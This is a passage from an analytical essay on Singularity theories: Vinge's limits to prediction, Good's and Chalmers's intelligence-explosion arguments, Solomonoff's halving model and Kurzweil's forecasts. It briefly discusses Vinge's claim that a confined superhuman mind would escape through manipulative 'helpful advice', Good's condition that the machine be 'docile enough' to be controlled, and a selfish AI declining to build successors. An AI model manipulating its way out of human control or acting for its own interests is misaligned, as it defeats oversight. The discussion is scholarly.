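The third step fits Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue, which is about predicting individual moves. But a beginner who sits down against a strong chess computer can be almost certain of losing, without being able to name any of the moves. Chess federations even have a formula for this, the Elo system, which calculates a player's expected score per game from the difference D between the two players' ratings:

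expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated 400 points higher than their opponent can expect to score 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points higher can expect 0.99. The formula does not include openings or tactics. The fourth step therefore does not follow from the third, because you can predict an outcome without knowing how the stronger player will achieve it.

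Vinge uses the same reasoning to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. In his example, you are confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you. He has little doubt that within a few years of your own time, you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He doesn't say what the advice would be, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

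However, someone predicting the winner of a chess game knows two things that a forecaster of superhuman minds would not. The first is the players' ratings, which come from a record of past games. A new kind of mind would have no such record. The second is what each player is trying to do. If you don't know whether a mind wants to cure diseases or cover the planet with solar panels, you can predict very little about the outcome, even if you know that the mind will probably succeed. Its builders might try to settle its goals by giving it rules, but Vinge expected this to fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

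### What physics and economics still rule out

Some forecasts don't depend on anyone's reasons. The nearest star after the Sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so a message sent on the day a superintelligence arrives would take at least 4.2 years to reach it. Energy is also limited. The Earth intercepts roughly 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses, so a solar-powered economy on Earth that doubled its energy use every month would reach that limit in a little over a year, no matter who ran it.

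Even if a smarter-than-human intelligence discovered that our physics is wrong, its new theory would still have to fit the measurements that supported the old one. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, gives almost the same path for a thrown stone as Newton's. Physical limits backed by such measurements are therefore safer to rely on than forecasts about what people will want to buy.

Economic reasoning is less secure but more informative about how such a world might work. In the 1998 discussion, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that people have always had more ideas than they could implement, and that the rate at which society can absorb changes has long limited progress. Faster thinking alone would not remove this limit. He also noted that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that much faster computers did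 not speed up progress much in the twentieth century. These points weaken Vinge's inference from faster simulation to faster history, but they don't rule out a large effect from minds that could do everything humans do.

We can also predict some effects of competition among greater minds without following their thoughts. If several of them need the same scarce energy and materials, the wasteful ones will tend to lose out to the efficient ones. Hanson later wrote a book applying economics to a society of emulated brains. But a single mind with no rivals would not be under competitive pressure to be efficient.

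The programmer Hal Finney addressed the comparison with lower animals. He argued that insects understand nothing about human society, but their instincts still let them predict the parts of human behaviour that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and lice and cockroaches have lived off us successfully. We might similarly predict some simple things about posthuman minds while missing most of what they think. However, insects' instincts evolved over countless encounters with large animals, so they work against a grabbing hand, which resembles an ordinary predator, but not against a new insecticide.

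### The strong claim and the weak claim

Vinge moved between a stronger and a weaker version of his position. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he took the stronger one, calling things after the Singularity "completely unknowable". In the 1998 email discussion, he said only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and that he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, even if he had no business doing so. In 2005 he described it as "intrinsically less knowable". But by 2007 he was using the flatworm comparison, which is closer to the stronger version.

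The strong claim is false if physics holds, and it contradicts Vinge's other views. In his 1993 essay, he predicts that the world after the Singularity will have extremely high-bandwidth networks and minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves. He also says humans are free to set the initial conditions and make things go less badly. If nobody could foresee anything, there would be no reason to prefer one set of initial conditions to another.

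These objections don't refute the weak claim, which is that we can no longer predict the details. The claim separates forecasts that depend on modelling human beings from those that don't, so it has more content than Hanson suggested when he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

| Forecast for the world after greater minds arrive | What it rests on | Does it hold? |
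|---|---|---|
| No message reaches the nearest star in under 4.2 years | Relativity | Yes, unless the theory is wrong |
| A greater mind beats humans in a contest it wants to win | Its greater ability | Very probably, if we know what it wants |
| Efficient minds gain ground on wasteful ones | Competition for scarce resources | Only if there are rivals |
| Which inventions come next, and when | Experience of human researchers | No |
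| What people will earn in forty years | Experience of human economies | No |

The forecasts that fail are also the ones people use most. A pension fund, for example, has to estimate wages, prices and lifespans decades ahead, and knowing the speed of light doesn't narrow those estimates.

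## The Singularity as an intelligence explosion

Vinge's argument about prediction assumes minds far greater than ours but doesn't explain how they would become so intelligent. The usual explanation is an intelligence explosion, in which each improved mind designs a still better one. Chalmers treats this as the core meaning of "Singularity", and he applies the term even if no quantity goes to infinity.

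### Good's argument

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a possible mechanism, in which engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then build one with the intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively from then on, far faster than any science ever had.

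In 1965, Good put the argument more tightly, in a passage quoted by Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

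An intelligence explosion requires machines that can design better machines than themselves, but a machine that designs better than humans do will not necessarily be able to do this. Chalmers argues that the first such machine can if humans built it, because it is then one of the machines that humans can design, and a better designer can improve on it. But the next machine is designed by a machine, so being a better designer than humans no longer guarantees that it can improve on itself. The process continues only if each gain in intelligence brings a large enough gain in design ability.

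Good's passage ends by saying that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition, which concerns whether humans can safely stop inventing. The explosion itself could happen with a disobedient machine. The condition is an odd safeguard, because people would have to trust the machine's advice about control before they controlled it. Good wanted the machine anyway, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

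Good's predicted dates for the machine were too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations).

Good also saw two ways the process might stall. A selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, though he bet that it didn't. If it did, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might find a way past it.

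### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents have to say which part they reject. It uses his stages of AI (human level), AI+ (beyond the most intelligent human) and AI++ (far beyond that):

1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Conclusion: there will be AI++.

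Every line of the argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. The timing is deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so a sufficiently close emulation of it would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second argument could fail if evolution needed extraordinary luck.

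Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation on its own isn't obviously extendible either, though fast emulations might help researchers find a method that is.

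The amplification premise contains Good's loop. If an AI+ exceeds its maker's intelligence by some ratio, it builds a successor that exceeds its own by at least the same ratio, and the successor does the same. If AI++ means some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, enough rounds will reach it.

### The assumption that carries the weight

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the idea that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

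If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in an example Chalmers gives, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine still builds a better one. So there could be no explosion even if Good is right that each machine can improve on itself.

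Chalmers offers only modest support for the proportionality thesis. He argues that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can separate someone who invents the computer from someone who invents nothing important. This is weak evidence about machines, because it is a single case from the top of the human range and other people were also designing computers at the time. None of the 27 journal commentators on his paper focused on the thesis, which mildly disappointed him. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, has since attacked the growth assumptions behind it.

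AI researchers are divided on a related claim. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed them on the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that it is broadly correct, the same range as in 2016. That is substantial support, but it is opinion about a feedback loop that none of the respondents had observed.

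### What could stop it

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money, and motivational ones. In the motivational cases, people or machines could take the next step but don't want to, or someone prevents them. For example, an AI+ might decide that creating a more capable successor was against its own interests, which is Good's problem of the selfish machine.

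Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He discussed them with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, who agreed that the government would not block smarter-than-human AI (AI+), because a foreign power might then build it first. One AI+ with a strong desire to create successors might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. But if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to restrain it.

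Some obstacles would remove the ability to build a better mind, and these do not count as defeaters. Human intelligence might already be close to the maximum, or we might be not quite intelligent enough to build anything smarter than ourselves. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit an upper limit. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but argues that even then, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

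### Solomonoff's halving model

The proportionality thesis includes no timescale. If each of the 49 generations took two years, reaching 100 times human intelligence would take 98 years, which is too slow to count as an explosion. Faster thinking could shorten that time. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled this effect in 1985, and the philosopher Toby Ord explains his model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

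Computing speeds have doubled at fairly regular intervals, a pattern related to Moore's law. Suppose AI takes over the research that produces the doublings and runs on the chips it develops. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

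Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The growth is hyperbolic because each doubling shortens the wait for the next. Chalmers combines this speedup with rising intelligence. If each generation is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, all 49 generations and infinitely many more fit into the four years.

The speed does not have to double each round to become infinite in a finite time. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding that a quadratic speed-up is enough but a linear one isn't. Suppose the first round takes two years. If round n runs n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 + 2/4 + 2/9 + … years, which adds up to about 3.3. If it runs only n times as fast, they take 2 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … years, which grows without limit, so the speed never becomes infinite.

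Ord regards Solomonoff's model as instructive but impractical. Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital, physics limits how fast computers can become, and manufacturers need time to produce each new generation of chips. To see the effect of the manufacturing delay, suppose the first two-year round consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of manufacturing, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten the manufacturing at all:

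| Doublings completed | Solomonoff's model | With six months of manufacturing in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 3 years | 3.25 years |
| 3 | 3.5 years | about 4.1 years |
| 10 | about 34 hours short of 4 years | about 8 years |
| 20 | about 2 minutes short of 4 years | about 13 years |

With the delay, the doublings still speed up, but none takes less than six months. Growth approaches an ordinary exponential and never becomes infinite. Computers would still get about 16,000 times faster within ten years, so the change would be large even without a mathematical singularity.

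### When the optimiser itself changes

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) remarks that if Solomonoff's reasoning is right, Moore's law implies its own breakdown. Progress would become faster than the law predicts, because the computers it describes would have taken over the research from humans.

Yudkowsky makes a similar case about intelligence in general. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he argued that past trends are a poor guide to machines that improve themselves. He calls a process that steers events towards particular outcomes an optimiser. Natural selection is a slow optimiser that produced a much faster one, the human brain. People invented writing, science and computers, but they could not use these inventions to redesign the brain. So all the historical curves of technological progress show what roughly the same kind of brain can do. An AI that rewrites its own program, however,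 changes the optimiser that will make the next change.

The growth equation gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose technology grows exponentially (φ = 1) while researchers' abilities stay fixed. If their abilities then start to rise in proportion to the technology, φ becomes 2 and growth turns hyperbolic. Yudkowsky expects self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate sharply, because only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would keep progress steady.

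This is a good reason not to extrapolate old curves through such a change, but it doesn't show which way the new curve would bend. An AI could change its own optimiser and still see its gains fall from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Human ability hasn't been entirely constant either, since a person who knows algebra and has a computer can solve problems that defeated people with equally good brains 3,000 years ago. Hanson had already pointed out that much faster computers did not speed up progress much in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky could answer that those computers did only a small part of the research and human brains did the rest. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much changes when machines take over the rest.

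### Faster or more intelligent

Solomonoff's model is about speed, and Hutter asks whether an explosion of speed would also be one of intelligence. He imagines a society of simulated minds living in a virtual world. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no difference, except that the world outside seems to slow down. Human observers could at first record events in the simulation and replay them slowly, but eventually they would fall too far behind. They might not even recognise what they saw as intelligence, because an efficient society would compress its information, and fully compressed information looks like random noise.

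If only the minds speed up, and not their surroundings, they can think for longer about each observation. This should lead to better decisions, but they also get less new information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

Some tasks also have a best possible performance. Nobody can improve on perfect play at noughts and crosses, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take an impossible amount of computing, so programs can only get closer to it. Suppose a chess program's score is I, and perfect play scores 1. A program that improves from 0.9 to 0.999 gains a little under 0.1. If we use 1/(1 − I) instead, the same improvement takes it from 10 to 1,000, and perfect play scores infinity. The new scale has a mathematical singularity, but the programs play the same chess. Chalmers similarly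 accepts that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, so he limits it to scales that match our intuitive judgements.

Hutter doesn't think humans are near the top of any sensible scale of intelligence. Dogs are less intelligent than humans, not just slower, and he sees no good reason why such differences should stop at the human level. He leaves open whether progress beyond that level would count as an intelligence explosion, but he finds it implausible that minds could explode in intelligence on a fixed amount of computing power just by improving their algorithms.

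### Three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, take that version much more seriously. They distinguish three loops by what the AI improves:

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay in each round | Room for improvement | Chance that progress accelerates through this loop alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms, training data and other software | Months, to train a new model | About a trillionfold | About 50% |
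| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | About a millionfold | About 65% |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, using robots | Years, to build the factories | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth | About 80% |

The fourth column refers to effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. The percentages are rough judgements that exclude human obstacles such as regulation and war.

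If the software loop is strong enough by itself, it produces a software intelligence explosion, which Hutter finds implausible. The case for it depends on how much better algorithms could get on the same chips. Davidson and colleagues start by comparing AI training with human learning. If training the first AI at the level of top humans takes 10^29 calculations, and a human learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, then human learning is 100,000 times more efficient, so that much improvement is evidently possible. Their estimate includes a further ten-millionfold improvement beyond the brain's efficiency, which is far more speculative. Hutter gives no estimate of his own, so the comparison with the brain is the better evidence, but it doesn't show how quickly an AI could find the improvements.

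An AI-technology explosion would need both the software and chip technology loops, and Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75%. They put it at about 90% for a full-stack explosion, which would need all three loops. The production loop makes acceleration more likely because robots can build robots. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and if they also improve robot technology, growth accelerates unless resources run short.

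The explosions could come in sequence. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, better software raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further progress waits for new chips and factories. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months and shortens the delays in the other two loops before it slows down. Davidson and colleagues consider a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, partly because training a new model takes about three months.

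Which loop dominates would also affect who controls the outcome. A software explosion would favour whoever already had the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely a company in the United States. A full-stack explosion would give more influence to countries that can build factories quickly, including China.

### The causal loop

Unlike the other meanings of the Singularity, an intelligence explosion requires a causal loop, in which intelligent minds design more intelligent ones. Human engineers might build a mind far more intelligent than any person, but it might work only on number theory and never design a successor. That would satisfy the Singularity Institute's definition, and Vinge's limit to prediction might also apply, but there would be no explosion. Technology can accelerate without the loop too, because more people go into research or investors spend more on it.

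Rapid AI progress is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion is under way. Suppose a company's models improve twice as fast this year as last year. If the company has also doubled its research staff and tripled its stock of chips, its own AI may have contributed very little to the speedup. To find out, the company could take AI tools away from some of its research teams and compare their progress with that of the others.

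Even a large difference would confirm only part of the loop. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. For an explosion to occur, the tools also have to help produce successors that are better at research, and those successors have to do the same, with gains that don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next.

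## The Singularity as accelerating technology

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built early machines for reading print and recognising speech, expects a Singularity without a sudden take-off. He thinks technology has always been accelerating and will eventually move too fast for an unaided human to follow. The essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes this case, and the book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) expands on it. A sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024. Kurzweil accepts that growth will always be finite, and uses "the Singularity" to mean a period of change so rapid that it looks like a break in human history.

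### Why technology would keep speeding up

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" starts from the fact that engineers use one generation of tools to build the next. The designers of the first computers drew them on paper, while later designers used computers. A technology that improves also attracts money, so more people work on it.

Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and thinks each one follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and a levelling-off. In an essay reissued in *celebrating*, a collection for the book's fifteenth anniversary, Kurzweil (2020) describes how one paradigm replaces another. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors had already found a market in portable radios. He counts five paradigms in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors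 and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, agrees that S-curves follow one another. But he argues in *there will be no singularity extended* (2011) that growth slows down between them, so they don't add up to a smooth exponential. Kurzweil's best evidence against this is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, in which computing per dollar kept growing through all five paradigms. The plot rebuts his claim about computing, but not about technology in general.

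Kurzweil says that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Counting each decade at its final speed gives his figure, but if the speed rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. Neither number means much, because nobody can measure a year of progress across all technologies. The speed and price of computing can be measured, which is why his predicted dates depend on it.

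### The equations behind the law

The 2001 essay includes a small model of the feedback. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The first version has two assumptions:

V = c₁ × W

growth of W per year = c₂ × V

More knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and better computers produce knowledge proportionally faster. Substituting the first relation into the second makes the growth rate of knowledge, W, equal to c₁c₂ × W. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow at a constant percentage rate, which is ordinary exponential growth.

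But the 49 machines did better than that. Kurzweil found that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To reproduce this, he adds spending on computation, N, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

growth of W per year = c₂ × N × V = c₁c₂N × W

The percentage growth rate is now c₁c₂N, which itself rises exponentially, so the result is a double exponential. If k is the growth rate of spending and a is the starting value of c₁c₂N, the solution is:

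W = W₀ × exp[(a/k) × (e^(kt) − 1)]

The essay's own final formula has t² in the exponent, which would make the growth rate rise by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. This looks like a slip, since the curve Kurzweil fits to his data is a true double exponential:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | What $1,000 buys on this curve (calculations per second) | Time to double |
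|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2024 | about 2 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | about 10^26 | 8 months |

Because the doubling time shrinks on this curve, $1,000 buys as much computing as all human brains combined by 2049. If the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years after 2000, that would not happen until about 2068.

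The faster-than-exponential growth in Kurzweil's model rests on an unstated assumption that improvements never get harder to find. This amounts to setting φ to 1 in the growth equation from the first section. If φ is below 1, exponentially rising spending gives only ordinary exponential growth. For example, if φ is ½ and spending doubles every two years, computing per dollar settles into doubling every year. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has taken ever more labour and capital, which suggests that improvements do get harder to find.

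### From the brain to 2029

To predict dates from the curve, Kurzweil needs an estimate of how much computation a brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

Kurzweil later preferred to estimate the computing needed to do the job of a known part of the brain, then scale up to the whole. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that tissue, which suggests roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. A similar calculation from simulated hearing also gives 10^14, and one from the cerebellum gives 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be cautious. He says reproducing a particular person's mind neuron by neuron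 might take 10^19.

These estimates assume that tissue doing other jobs needs about as much computation per gram or per neuron. They could be far off, but Kurzweil argues that this would barely change the date of the Singularity. If they were too low by a factor of 1,000, it would arrive only about eight years later, and if they were too low by a factor of a billion, about 21 years later. He is right that exponential growth limits the effect of large errors, but his figures assume that doubling times keep shrinking. If computing power just kept doubling once a year, the delays would be about 10 and 30 years.

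In the 2005 book, Kurzweil projects from the price trend alone that $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2025. He brings the date forward to around 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet. He then allows about a decade for the software, so he expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. To pass, a computer must converse so that a judge can't tell it from a person. His usual date is 2029. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that an AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do".

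The extra decade is the weakest part of the derivation, because the price curve does not measure progress in software. Kurzweil expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by scanning it, and noted that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that scans can double in detail every year while insight into how the brain works grows at a steady pace.

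### Why the Singularity comes in 2045

Under the Singularity Institute's definition, the first machine slightly smarter than a human would be enough, and that could arrive very soon after 2029. Kurzweil himself says that a computer at the human level will necessarily soar past it. But he reserves the word for a much larger change, measured against the whole of humanity:

1. Ten billion people with brains of 10^16 calculations per second each have a combined capacity of 10^26.
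2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys at least 10^17 calculations per second. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines add at least 10^26.
3. This only equals the capacity of living humans, so Kurzweil says it is not yet the Singularity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. The same trillion dollars now adds 10^35 a year, a billion times the capacity of all humans.

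He sets the date at 2045 because he considers a billionfold expansion profound enough. That threshold does not follow from the model, and a thousandfold threshold would put the date in the 2030s.

Going from 10^26 to 10^35 takes 30 doublings, which Kurzweil fits into about 13 years, or roughly five months each. Counting specialised chips and idle computers raises his starting figure to as much as 10^29, which leaves 20 doublings of about eight months each. The date therefore depends on the double exponential. With yearly doublings, the same calculation gives the 2050s or 2060s.

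Yudkowsky's objection to extending old curves past the arrival of self-improving machines applies here too, because Kurzweil's curve continues for 16 years after 2029. Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves ever faster, but he thinks this is how the old trend will continue. Vinge claims that nobody can see past the event horizon, and Kurzweil answers that humans can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life beyond it.

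### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by adding them to their own brains. In the reissued essays, he argues that people will want to do this because biological intelligence is more or less fixed and machine intelligence will overtake it around 2030. He imagines nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, that travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with neurons. They could multiply the brain's hundred trillion connections by a million. Today's implants connect to a few thousand points at most. In the 2024 book, the nanobots link the brain to extra layers of simulated neurons in the cloud, and he describes the Singularity as the point where this gives people millions of times the computing power they were born with.

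He insists that the result will still be human, because people designed the machines and because civilisation already consists of humans and machines together. This is harder to accept if the non-biological part of our intelligence is a billion times more powerful than the biological part. The biological part would then contribute a billionth of the total, and it is not obvious why anyone would keep it.

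Kurzweil predicts that people who decline the implants will see the machines as "transcendent servants" that meet all their needs with a tiny fraction of their capacity. That may be affordable, but the price of computing doesn't determine whether the machines would want to do it.

Kurzweil also questions whether a person would survive the gradual replacement of their brain. Suppose surgeons replace his neurons one at a time with electronic equivalents, and he feels like the same person after every step. The end result is the same as if they had scanned him, built a copy and destroyed the original, and he thinks the copy would be someone else. So he might not survive gradual replacement either. He leaves this unresolved, noting that our bodies already replace their particles all the time. His account of the Singularity as something that happens to us, rather than to our successors, depends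 on the answer.

### The milestone charts

Kurzweil's most famous charts go beyond computing. They plot major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, by how long ago each happened and how long it took for the next to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, which means the gaps between events get shorter.

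The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil chose many of the early evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on his selection. He combined fifteen lists of key events, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and got the same result. Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, had grouped the events from these lists into 28 milestones, which also lie near a straight line.

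But fifteen lists can share the same bias. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, and that alone can produce a straight line on this kind of chart. Suppose a family remembers an emigration 120 years ago, a house purchase 40 years ago, a wedding 12 years ago, a new job 4 years ago and a holiday 14 months ago. The gaps are 80, 28, 8 and 2.8 years. Each gap is roughly two thirds of the time since the event that began it, so the points form a nearly straight line, even though the pace of events in the family's life isn't increasing.

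Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, credits Kurzweil with showing that many fields besides computer chips improve exponentially. He also notes that the milestone chart measures time backwards from the day someone draws it. The line therefore always points to a Singularity at about that day, and a chart drawn in 1900 would have pointed to 1900.

Kurzweil can answer that some of the acceleration is too large to be an illusion of memory. A billion years ago, not much happened in a million years, whereas the web went from invention to mass use in about a decade. That seems broadly right as history, but it doesn't establish a curve precise enough to predict dates.

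In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that an exponential trend through his milestones predicted new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. He prefers an S-curve, which put the fastest change around 1990, according to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*. Kurzweil's dates are based on the price of computing, so the missing milestones don't directly affect them.

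Counting milestones also involves judgement, since someone could include the smartphone, gene editing or deep learning. Modis expects the next milestone around 2033 and thinks it could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That is only four years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, but the two men disagree much more about what comes afterwards.

### The knee of the curve

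Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend turns explosive. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) points out that an exponential function has no knee, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made the same objection. On a chart with a linear scale, an exponential always seems to take off at about 1% of its final height, which is about seven doublings before the right-hand edge. Extending the chart by ten doublings moves the apparent knee ten doublings later.

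Kurzweil defines the knee as the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, and illustrates it with lily pads that double in number every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when the owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The definition is reasonable here because the lake has a fixed size to compare the growth with. For computing, the comparison could be with the human brain. But the position of the knee then depends on what the curve is compared with, so the curve alone can't show that we have reached it.

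In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis defines the "knee" differently. If growth follows an S-curve, the knee is roughly where it starts to fall behind the exponential, and the growth still to come is only about ten times what has already happened.

Hofstadter also denied that past trends in technology are laws like the laws of physics. An earlier attempt to derive such a law supports him. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction, and he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Kurzweil could reply that coal was only one paradigm, but that reply would explain away any failed trend unless he could say in advance which technology comes next. He favoured carbon nanotubes as the successor to flat silicon chips, but they have not replaced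 silicon.

Modis, whom a journal asked to review the 2005 book, is harsher. In *The Singularity Myth*, he calls this kind of work "para-science" that neglects precise definitions and estimates of uncertainty. His criticism about uncertainty is hard to dismiss, since Kurzweil gives single years for events decades away.

### The forecasts against the record

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and found 86% correct or essentially correct. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentator's review of his 2005 forecasts, concludes that he is good at predicting the direction of technology, but that he is less accurate the further ahead he looks and is reluctant to admit mistakes. The predictions below show the same pattern, though they are not a random sample.

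| Prediction | Due | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10^16 calculations per second | Early 2010s | Correct: Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Glasses and contact lenses write displays onto the retina, and computers disappear from view | 2009 | Wrong: most people still use ordinary screens |
| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year | About 2011 | Wrong: US life expectancy rose by about two years in total from 2000 to 2024 |
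| Drugs let people eat as much as they like without gaining weight | 2010 to 2015 | Late and different: US regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and it works mainly by reducing appetite |
| Scientists understand in detail how every region of the brain works | About 2025 | Wrong |
| Nanotechnology can make almost any physical product | 2020s | No sign of it so far |

The prediction of retinal displays comes from Kurzweil's *Accelerating Intelligence*. His prediction about weight-loss drugs was one of his best. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, expected such drugs in fifty years, and Kurzweil told him they would take five to ten. They took 18, so Kurzweil was much closer, though he had the wrong mechanism in mind.

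The price of computing matters most, because the other dates depend on it. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card in 2025 at $1,999 and rates it at about 10^14 standard calculations per second, or 3.4 × 10^15 at very low precision. So $1,000 bought between 5 × 10^13 and 1.7 × 10^15 calculations per second, depending on precision, which is 6 to 200 times less than the 10^16 that Kurzweil expected by then.

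In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. His 2001 curve gives an increase of nearly 500,000 times over the same period. The reported increase works out to one doubling every 16 or 17 months, so the doubling time has stopped shrinking. The book's long-run chart is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means growth is an ordinary exponential.

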